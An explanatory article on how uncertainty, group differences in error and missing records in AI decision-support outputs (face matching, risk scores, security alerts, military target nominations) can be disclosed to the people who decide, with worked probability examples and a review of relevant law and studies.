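# Showing uncertainty, bias and missing data to people who decide with AI in policing, cybersecurity and defence

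## What the systems produce and what people decide

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, an alert, a candidate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Police forces use such systems to identify faces in camera recordings or to estimate who may offend again. Security teams use them to pick likely attacks out of millions of logged events, and armed forces use them to find possible targets in drone video and intercepted signals. The software processes far more data than the staff could. It also makes mistakes, which mostly affect people who don't use it.

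Disclosure is any information the decision-maker sees about an output's likely error, bias or missing data. Whether it helps depends a good deal on what the output is and what the person can do about it. A face match and a nominated target may both appear on a screen as a label, often with a number beside it, but the numbers measure different things. A mistaken arrest is also easier to put right than a mistaken air strike.

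### A police face search

British police run over 25,000 searches a month on the facial images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software then finds the face, turns its features into a numerical template and compares it with those in the database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the software rates the two images. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two images show the same person.

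The threshold is the score above which a system reports a result. Some live systems in British policing use 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a lower threshold, a system flags more of the people police are looking for, but also more strangers who resemble them.

A database search returns a candidate list of the images that the software found most similar to the original picture. If the database has no picture of the culprit, the list can still contain faces, all of them of other people. A trained operator compares the candidates with the original picture by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it alongside the other evidence. The Home Office describes a match as only ever "one piece of intelligence", so the investigator needs corroborating evidence that does not depend on the system's output, such as phone records that place the suspect near the scene.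 A witness picking the suspect out of a line-up is weaker support than it seems, because the software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit.

Live facial recognition shortens this chain. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert a nearby officer, who has to decide on the spot whether to stop the person.

### A risk score for a person or a place

Risk scores are based on records of past events. To score a person, a statistical model trained on the histories of many other people turns facts such as age and earlier arrests into a number or a risk band. Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, used a tool of this kind, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, for several years. It sorted people in custody into high, moderate and low risk of offending over the next two years, and a custody officer considered the band when deciding whether to offer someone a rehabilitation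 programme instead of prosecution. To score places, software divides a city into small areas and estimates from reported crimes where the next ones will happen. A supervisor then decides where to send patrols.

A person's score describes how often people with similar records went on to offend. It does not reflect what this particular person intends to do. The custody officer can check whether the inputs are right, but cannot yet check the prediction because the event has not happened. An investigator trying to identify a face on CCTV, by contrast, can establish whose it is.

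### A security alert

An organisation's security software records who logs in to its laptops, servers and network equipment, which programs run and which addresses each machine contacts. Detection rules and trained models compare these events with known attack methods or with the machine's normal activity. For example, the software might raise an alert with a severity label when an accountant's account logs in at three in the morning from a new country and starts copying files. An analyst in the security operations centre, the team that watches such alerts, has to work out whether a thief is using the account or the accountant is on holiday. The analyst looks at related events, perhaps rings the accountant, and then closes the alert, passes it to a senior colleague or acts, for instance by disabling the account or disconnecting the laptop from the network.

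An alert's severity rating commonly expresses how bad the attack would be if it were real, sometimes combined with the software's estimate of how likely it is to be real. An analyst who reads "critical" as "probably true" has therefore misread the rating. A machine without monitoring software raises no alerts, so an analyst who sees none can't tell from that alone whether the network is safe or unmonitored.

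### A military target nomination

Military systems analyse drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted communications. A model may draw a box round an object and label it a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.9. Other software combines such detections with other reports and proposes targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System does this kind of work. It became a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a deliberate strike, staff officers check the proposed target against other intelligence, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon and take legal advice. A commander then approves or refuses the attack.

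The 0.9 beside the box covers only a small part of what the commander has to decide, at most whether the object is a launcher. It doesn't cover whether the launcher works or is a decoy, who is in the house next door, or whether the picture dates from this morning or last month.

### Uncertainty, uneven error and missing data

A decision-maker in any of these positions might want to know about three weaknesses, and a display that covers one may leave out the others.

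Uncertainty about the case at hand is the chance that this output is wrong. A system can express it well only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Test results are often reported in other ways, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent or harmless cases that the system flags, or precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly what the system says. Figures from POST for the Metropolitan Police show how much these measures can differ. In 2024–25 the force's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true. The ten mistakes gave a false positive rate of 0.0003%, but they made up about 0.5% of the alerts. An officer who has just received an alert needs the precision, which depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all the cases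 examined. A correct identification does not settle what action to take, and the 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests.

Uneven error is a difference in performance between groups of people, which an average hides. POST reports that 2025 tests of a common facial recognition algorithm for searching police databases found more false positives for Black and Asian faces. An operator who knows only the overall error rate will therefore trust some possible matches too much. The error rate for a person's group cannot show whether a particular match is wrong, but it does affect how strongly the match score counts as evidence against that person.

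Data coverage is the share of relevant real-world cases that the records contain. Even a complete file can be out of date. Durham's tool used only the force's own records, so it did not account for offences in other parts of the country. Missing data is harder to display than uncertainty or bias because a model has no information about records it never received. The model can therefore return an estimate with a narrow uncertainty range even when half the history is missing from the file.

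### Approving each action or watching many

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each consequential action. The alternative is supervision, in which the system acts, often many times a minute, while a person watches and can step in. Security teams use supervision when they let software isolate machines automatically and have an analyst review the cases afterwards. Crews on warships and at bases use it when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each interception.

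The two arrangements need different kinds of disclosure. Someone who approves a single strike can use a statement of uncertainty about that target. Someone who supervises two hundred automatic actions has no time to read two hundred such statements, and would benefit more from a warning that conditions no longer match those in which the system was reliable.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The revised doctrine presents the human in the loop as current practice and envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Arguments about such statements are hard to settle when people use the terms loosely.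 According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which Pentagon policy defines differently.

A human in the loop is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the software, and for the right reasons. Automation bias means following a system's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known it was. The revised doctrine warns commanders about this kind of over-reliance, according to Mail.ru's summary of the Bloomberg story. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system's advice when it is right.

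A disclosure can lead people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. If software is right in 90 cases out of 100, an analyst who accepts every suggestion makes ten errors. Suppose a warning then leads the analyst to reject ten suggestions. If those are the ten wrong ones, no errors remain. If the analyst picks the ten at random, about nine of them will have been correct, and the total number of errors rises to about eighteen. A study that reports only that people relied on the system less after a warning has not shown that they decided better.

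### What proportionality means

In its general sense, proportionality requires that an action's aim and the strength of the grounds for acting justify the harm done. The law defines the word more exactly, and its legal meaning differs between peace and war.

In human rights law, courts ask four questions about a measure that interferes with a right such as privacy: whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable (able to advance that aim at all), whether it is necessary (or whether something less intrusive would do as well), and whether it strikes a fair balance between the public benefit and the harm to the person. When police use a face match to investigate a burglary, their aim is legitimate however poor the software is, but doubt about the match matters to the other three questions. Arresting the wrong man does not solve the burglary. A call to his employer might show that he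 was at work, with far less harm to him, and a weak match can justify that call even when it falls far short of justifying a dawn arrest. The proportionate response to an uncertain output is therefore often a smaller step, somewhere between full action and none. After a live facial recognition alert, Home Office guidance requires British officers to form reasonable grounds that the person is responsible for an offence before making an arrest.

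The law of armed conflict applies a narrower test. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule allows some civilian deaths, and commanders are judged by what was foreseeable. It also presupposes that the target is military. The risk that the software has picked out the wrong building falls mainly under the treaty's separate duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the proportionality rule. An honest range for the number of people inside a building is therefore relevant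 to proportionality, and the age of the imagery may be relevant to both duties.

Cyber responses don't fit either test neatly. Isolating one accountant's laptop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so weak grounds may be enough. If the machine runs a hospital's drug records, the analyst has to weigh the harm of the outage against the harm of letting an intruder spread, and consider whether blocking a single connection would be enough. Attribution, which means blaming a particular group or state for an attack, is much harder to take back. A government that blames another state may then impose sanctions or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits against a state that has itself broken the law. They must be commensurate with the injury and taken only against the state that was in fact responsible, so a government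 that acts on a mistaken attribution may itself break the law, even if its response is moderate.

### What the main rules require of the human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on CCTV against a database, and some tools that assess the risk of offending. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button.

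Remote biometric identification carries an extra safeguard. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have serious consequences, and it allows the system's operator to be one of the two. However, *Article 14* lifts the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police, who can do the most with a match, may therefore be exempt. Britain is outside the Act. Its sequence of operator and investigator looks like a two-person check, but an investigator who receives a match that a colleague has already confirmed is not obviously verifying it separately.

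These duties do not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is also unsettled how compliance will be tested. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A system could pass a checklist even if its users approve everything. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

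American weapons come under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not demand a human in the loop for every engagement. It distinguishes the following kinds of weapon:

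| Kind of system | Role of the human |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects the individual targets or specific target groups; the software may find, track and prioritise candidates |
| Autonomous | After activation, the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | A type of autonomous system in which an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs |

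A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

The directive also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these requirements concerns the probability that a target is wrong. Elsewhere the directive requires deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but an engineer could meet both requirements without showing the operator anything.

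The directive's scope leaves larger gaps. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system, so software that only nominates targets seems to fall outside it unless it forms part of a weapon. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force, because the decision to strike increasingly takes shape in that software. Neither the directive nor the EU's rules offer much to an analyst who handles security alerts, since the EU's high-risk list mostly leaves out tools used only for cybersecurity.

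The wording of the directive may already have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the directive was last updated in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year.

For US civilian agencies, the nearest equivalent is departmental policy. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September 2026 revision allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the policy, including its bans on certain uses, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group,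 objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer can grant waivers without independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

Some projects do not follow the guidance even where it is still in force. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some for identifying targets and some still at an early stage. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

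## What a probability can justify

A weak face match can justify a phone call but not a dawn arrest, because the harm of a mistake, relative to the benefit of a correct decision, is greater for the arrest. A short calculation using this ratio gives the minimum probability needed to justify each action.

### The bar for acting

Call the probability that the output is right p. Let B be the benefit of acting, compared with not acting, if the output is right, and let H be the harm of acting, compared with not acting, if it is wrong. On average, acting gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. It beats doing nothing when the gain exceeds the cost:

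p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses the same cut-off for a person who weighs the software's confidence against their own. The benefit B includes any harm that acting prevents. If a burglar would have gone on to break into more houses, preventing those burglaries counts towards the benefit of catching him.

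The bar is 90% if H is nine times B, and 10% if H is one ninth of B. An investigator with a possible face match can choose among steps with very different ratios of H to B, and the table gives invented example ratios.

| Step | Harm if wrong, relative to benefit if right | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Check the candidate against files the police already hold | 1/99 | 1% |
| Call the candidate's employer | 1/9 | 10% |
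| Visit the candidate at home | Equal | 50% |
| Arrest the candidate | 9 times | 90% |

Courts generally avoid putting a percentage on the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires, so the last row is not a statement of law.

Acting on an output that is probably wrong can be justified if the probability needed to act is low. Suppose isolating a laptop takes an hour of its user's working time, and leaving a real intruder on it would do the organisation fifty times as much harm. Isolating the laptop is then justified if the probability of an intruder is above 1/51, or about 2%. An analyst who isolates laptops over alerts that are false nine times out of ten may be deciding well, because a 10% chance of an intruder is above that threshold.

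The formula compares an action with doing nothing, but a smaller step is usually available. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an arrest would bring 10 units of benefit if right and do 10 units of harm if wrong. Its bar would be 50%. Now suppose that a visit would bring 6 units of benefit if right and do only 1 unit of harm if wrong. Choosing the arrest over the visit adds 4 units of benefit and 9 units of harm, so the bar for going straight to an arrest rises to 9/13, or about 69%. The legal question of necessity rests on the same comparison. In the table, H and B therefore stand for the harm and benefit that each step adds to the one above it.

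### A face search from start to finish

In a hypothetical search of 10 million records, one per person, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database and, if so, a 90% chance that the software finds them. On average, the search returns about 10 false candidates and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true ones. The chance that any given candidate is the culprit is therefore 0.45 / 10.45, or about 4%.

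A one-in-a-million chance of error applies to a single comparison, and the chance of error across a whole search can be much higher. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) distinguishes a false match, which is an error between two images, from a false positive identification, in which the whole search ends with the wrong person. If each of n comparisons has a small chance q of a false match, the chance of at least one in the search is roughly 1 − e^(−nq). *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) applies this formula to surveillance in general. Here q is one in a million and n is ten million, so nq is 10 and the chance is above 99.99%. Both figures accurately describe the same search, and a supplier could show either on the screen.

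Database size therefore affects what a match means. Forensic statisticians have argued for over two decades about whether finding a suspect by searching a DNA database weakens the evidence. Pollanen answers that it depends on how many false matches the search is expected to produce: DNA matches by chance are so rare that a larger database hardly matters, but in searches with many chance matches, the false ones outnumber the true one. If the police searched only 10,000 well-chosen records with a 10% chance of including the culprit, they could expect 0.09 true candidates and 0.01 false ones. A candidate would then be right 90% of the time, but the police would find the culprit far less often. Actual searches have used much larger databases. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) gives a range from tens of millions of images to over 70 billion.

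The 4% is an average over all candidates. The top-ranked one is probably more likely to be correct than the tenth, but the investigator cannot work out a probability for either from the similarity scores alone. At 4%, the table allows only a check of existing files.

Suppose the investigator checks whether a number-plate camera recorded the candidate's car near the scene, and that it did so for half of culprits and one in 200 innocent people. A positive result is then 100 times more likely if the candidate is guilty than if they are innocent. Over 1,000 such searches, the software would return about 450 culprits and 10,000 innocent people, and the camera check would pick out 225 culprits and 50 innocent people. A candidate whose car was recorded is therefore guilty in 225 of 275 cases, or 82%. That is enough for a visit but not for an arrest, which would need evidence 200 times more likely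 if the candidate is guilty.

The multiplication works only if the evidence is independent of the match, which rules out a line-up. Evidence is also weaker if investigators found it by searching everything they hold for something suspicious. Pollanen imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about one in 30 decillion (a decillion is 1 followed by 33 zeros). But because the system accepts any 15, it would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of one million.

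The 82% also depends on the assumed chance that the culprit is in the database, which nobody knows. If that chance is 20% instead of 50%, the result falls to 64%. Any score built on incomplete records also depends on its starting assumptions.

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) summarises the largest study of such searches, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false positive identification rates can differ 10-fold or even 100-fold between demographic groups. Suppose now that the person in the picture belongs to a group for which the software has a worse error rate, ten false matches per million comparisons, and that everything else stays the same.

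| | One false match per million | Ten false matches per million |
|---|---|---|
| False candidates per search | 10 | 100 |
| True candidates per search | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a candidate is right | 4% | 0.4% |
| After the camera evidence | 82% | 31% |
| Largest step the table allows after the evidence | Visit | Call to the employer |

An investigator who knows only the average error rate would visit the second candidate at home on grounds that justify only a phone call. To bring the probability back to 82%, the investigator would need evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the candidate is guilty than if the candidate is innocent. The search also adds ninety innocent people to the list, and even the file check, which requires a probability of at least 1%, is no longer justified for any of them.

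### Why "bias" has to name its measure

In the face search, one group has a higher false match rate and a lower chance that a candidate match is correct. Better software could improve both. Risk scores for people are a harder problem, because improving one reasonable measure of bias can worsen another.

The best-known case is COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible and that the second largely explains the first. For any group, the following equation holds, where r is the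 base rate and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk:

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a tool had a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% for both groups, the equation would give false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The developer could equalise those rates only by letting the precision or the miss rate differ between the groups.

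Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. Let x be the average score of those who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, r, so r = (1 − r)x + ry, which rearranges to r / (1 − r) = x / (1 − y). If x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is a perfect predictor, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that the result also applies to scores that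 people assign.

Someone using the H / (H + B) rule to decide about one person needs a probability that is calibrated within groups, meaning that it is correct for people in that person's group. For an innocent member of the public, the false positive rate matters more, because it is their chance of being wrongly flagged. If a screen is labelled "tested for bias" without naming the measure, the label could refer to either one. The base rates are also open to question, because they usually count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

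### When a calibrated score still misleads

Even a score that is calibrated for everyone can lead a sensible person astray, because the person usually knows something that the software does not. Suppose that a face-matching system gives real probabilities, either 40% or 60%, and that the officer who compares the images is either doubtful or confident before seeing the number. All four combinations are equally common, and the matches turn out to be right at these rates:

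| | Software: 40% | Software: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer doubtful | 10% | 60% |
| Officer confident | 70% | 60% |

The software is perfectly calibrated, since its columns average 40% and 60%. The officer's confidence is also informative, with averages of 35% when doubtful and 65% when confident. But the case for acting is strongest when the officer is confident and the score is 40%. This could happen if the low scores came from half-hidden faces and the officer had recognised a tattoo that the software ignores. At 60%, the officer and the software might be relying on the same facial resemblance. If the bar for acting is 65%, the officer should act only when confident and the score is 40%. An officer who places more trust in a higher score will never find this policy, because it requires a confident officer to act at 40% but not at 60%.

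Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that infinitely many such situations exist. They call a score human-aligned if the chance that the answer is yes never falls as either the person's confidence or the software's rises. With a perfectly aligned score, a person can decide optimally while trusting higher numbers more. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, a confident officer would then see 70% where the screen now shows 40%. The system would have to ask for the officer's own judgement before showing its number, which takes time but also records an independent opinion.

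The evidence that alignment helps in practice is mixed. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game in which 703 participants guessed the colour of a hidden card from a sample of the pack and an AI's probability. The experiment varied how well that probability fitted participants' own confidence. When a participant's first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. However, the experiment varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also differed in how good their own information was. A cleaner test kept the worst-aligned group's cards the same and realigned only the AI's probabilities, which raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 percentage points.

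Alignment may matter more over a long career than in a short game. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with alignment, people need to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, instead of learning by experience what each combination of their confidence and the software's is worth. An officer with five levels of confidence and a score from 1 to 100 would have to learn five cut-offs instead of 500 combinations. The proof assumes that the person finds out the truth after every decision, but investigators seldom find out whether a candidate they dropped was guilty.

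### Withholding an uncertain output or showing it with a warning

A model trained on few records from a group tends to give more uncertain outputs for its members, so any rule that treats uncertain outputs differently will affect that group more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two such rules. Selective abstention hides an output when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, so the person decides unaided. Selective friction still shows the output, but with a yellow flag.

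They argue against abstention because people from poorly recorded groups would get a decision made without the software more often than people from well-recorded groups, with whatever delay and inconsistency that brings. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An organisation that hides outputs would have to explain why showing them with a warning would not have been enough. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. If most of a model's mistakes about one group have high confidence scores, hiding its low-confidence answers removes more right answers than wrong ones.

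Sargeant and colleagues consider the flag legally safer but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. They worry most about a judge who sees "low risk, uncertain" and imposes a strict sentence anyway, because the override may reflect the judge's prejudices.

Another weakness of their flag is that it depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With a limit of 0.8, the system would flag probabilities between about 24% and 76%. An 85% match would carry no flag, even if arrest required 90%. A warning would be more useful if it depended on how close the probability is to the threshold for the decision. Entropy is also the same whether a 50% probability is based on thousands of similar cases or almost none.

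Three experiments outside policing tested how people respond when they learn that a system has withheld its advice, which is a way of showing them a limit and not just a score. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only pictures that the AI was too uncertain to classify. With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them that the AI had deferred to them raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. When the message also included the AI's uncertain prediction, which is close to selective friction, the reported averages imply that accuracy was about 59% and most of the gain disappeared.

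Withholding predictions worked less well in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 259 clinicians treated hypothetical patients with breathing failure, who could have several conditions at once. On the difficult diagnoses, the clinicians made correct treatment decisions 62% of the time on their own, 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions, and 55% when the system hid those predictions and showed a message deferring to the clinician. But when the predictions were hidden, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet many seem to have taken it to mean that the patient did not. The researchers also used the true diagnoses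 to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system would withhold less accurately.

In the third experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), the AI withheld advice on financial decisions at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of its advice than they did from an AI that always advised, while people who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less. The same design could therefore have opposite effects on a veteran detective and a new recruit.

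These results support withholding a verdict when a false alarm does more damage than a miss, as with a weak face match that could put the wrong person under suspicion. Withholding is harder to justify when people could take the lack of a verdict to mean that nothing is wrong. An analyst who sees no verdict on a suspicious login may treat it as harmless, much as the clinicians left conditions untreated.

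### Who sets the bar, and whether the number matters

The formula needs values for H and B that cannot be derived mathematically. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Those figures put the minimum probability for a high-risk rating anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Whoever chooses the cut-off also chooses the ratio, often without saying so. A police force that arrests people on a 31% chance of guilt is acting as if a correct arrest does more than twice as much good as a wrongful arrest does harm. The people who would be wrongly arrested have usually had no say in the ratio.

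Some would reject the weighing altogether, because the formula lets a large enough public benefit justify almost any harm to an innocent person, and rights exist partly to prevent that. A legal minimum, such as reasonable grounds for an arrest or the duty to verify a military target, can be understood as a requirement that must be met however large B is.

People also might not act on the number they see. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two models, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Applicants whose file showed the more favourable score were hardly any more likely to be admitted, even when the two scores were far apart.

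The officers in this experiment were shown different scores and were not told about the scores' limits. The result is partly reassuring, because an arbitrary choice between models did not determine anyone's outcome. But the officers also had essays and references, and they used the scores mainly to decide which files to read first. If a large change in the score does not affect such experts' decisions, a margin of error printed beside it may not either.

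## What missing records do to a score

Any probability that software calculates from past cases depends on which cases people recorded. A few missing records can distort it more than many would, depending on why the records are missing.

### Why the reason matters

Statisticians distinguish three cases of missing data. In the first, records are missing completely at random, as when a police server fails and loses a tenth of the month's burglary reports, regardless of their content. The surviving reports are still a fair sample, so estimates become less precise but not skewed.

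Other data may explain the gap. Drones photograph fewer vehicles on cloudy days, and the weather log shows which days were cloudy. If vehicle traffic is about the same on cloudy and clear days, an analyst can use the clear days to estimate the missing counts. Statisticians call this case "missing at random", a confusing name because the gaps look random only after the analyst has accounted for the weather.

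Missing records are hardest to handle when they are missing because of what they would have recorded. For example, crews hide rocket launchers but leave ordinary trucks in the open, and extortion victims stay silent because the extortionist threatens them.

Missing records can make an estimate wrong by far more than its margin of error. Suppose analysts count 400 military vehicles in drone images, 40 of them launchers. They estimate that launchers make up 10% of the vehicles, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If crews hid three quarters of their launchers and none of their trucks, there are really 160 launchers among 520 vehicles, or 31%. Ten times as many images of the same kind would shrink the margin to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 10%. The margin measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples collected in the same way, and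 the hidden launchers would be missing from all of them. Analysts can discover the error only from outside information, such as a captured inventory.

For crime, the outside information usually comes from a victimisation survey, which asks residents what happened to them and whether they told the police. If one neighbourhood has 90 reports and its residents report 60% of crimes, the estimate is 150 crimes. Another with 80 reports and a reporting rate of 40% has about 200. People often don't do this simple division, even when they have both numbers. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) showed 182 Colombian police captains the reports and reporting rates for pairs of fictional neighbourhoods, so the experiment tested disclosure of the data's limits and not just of a score. The captains correctly picked the neighbourhood with more crime 77% of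 the time when correcting for reporting rates didn't change the answer, but only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, when it did.

Few cities have surveys detailed enough for this. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An auditor can investigate areas with unusual patterns, but the comparison does not show how many crimes are missing from the records. It would also miss under-reporting that affected all the similar areas equally.

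### Outcomes seen only for some people

Police find out whether someone is carrying a knife only if they search that person, and a court finds out whether a defendant would offend on bail only if a judge grants it. In both cases an earlier human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes detention before trial as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the remaining outcomes predicts something narrower than its users think. In the bail example, its score describes defendants whom a judge had already considered safe enough to release.

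Suppose judges release 60 of every 100 defendants with a certain kind of record, and 6 of the 60 reoffend. A model gives everyone with that record a 10% risk of reoffending. It would pass a calibration test, because the test can use only the people who were free to reoffend. But the judges may have detained the other 40 because of something the file omits, such as a threat made in court. The true rate for the whole group, if released, could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 40 would have reoffended, to 46%, if all of them would have.

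The records alone cannot narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for cases where judges saw information that was not recorded. To get a single figure, it has to assume that, among people with the same recorded details, the decision to release was unrelated to the outcome.

Comparing strict and lenient judges can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Where courts assign cases almost at random, both kinds of judge see similar defendants, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on studies that use this fact. Suppose lenient judges release the same 60 people and 20 more, and 14 of the 80 reoffend. Since 6 of the first 60 reoffend, the additional 20 account for the other 8, a rate of 40%. The range for all 100 defendants then narrows to between 14% and 34%. Nobody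 releases the last 20, so their risk remains unknown. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so comparing judges can't show how they would have behaved if released.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Decisions about where to patrol also affect what data the police collect later. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but the police hold 60 records from the first and 40 from the second. If patrols always go to the first district and add 10 records each round, its share of the records rises from 60% to 69% after three rounds (90 of 130), even though patrols would have found just as much crime in the second.

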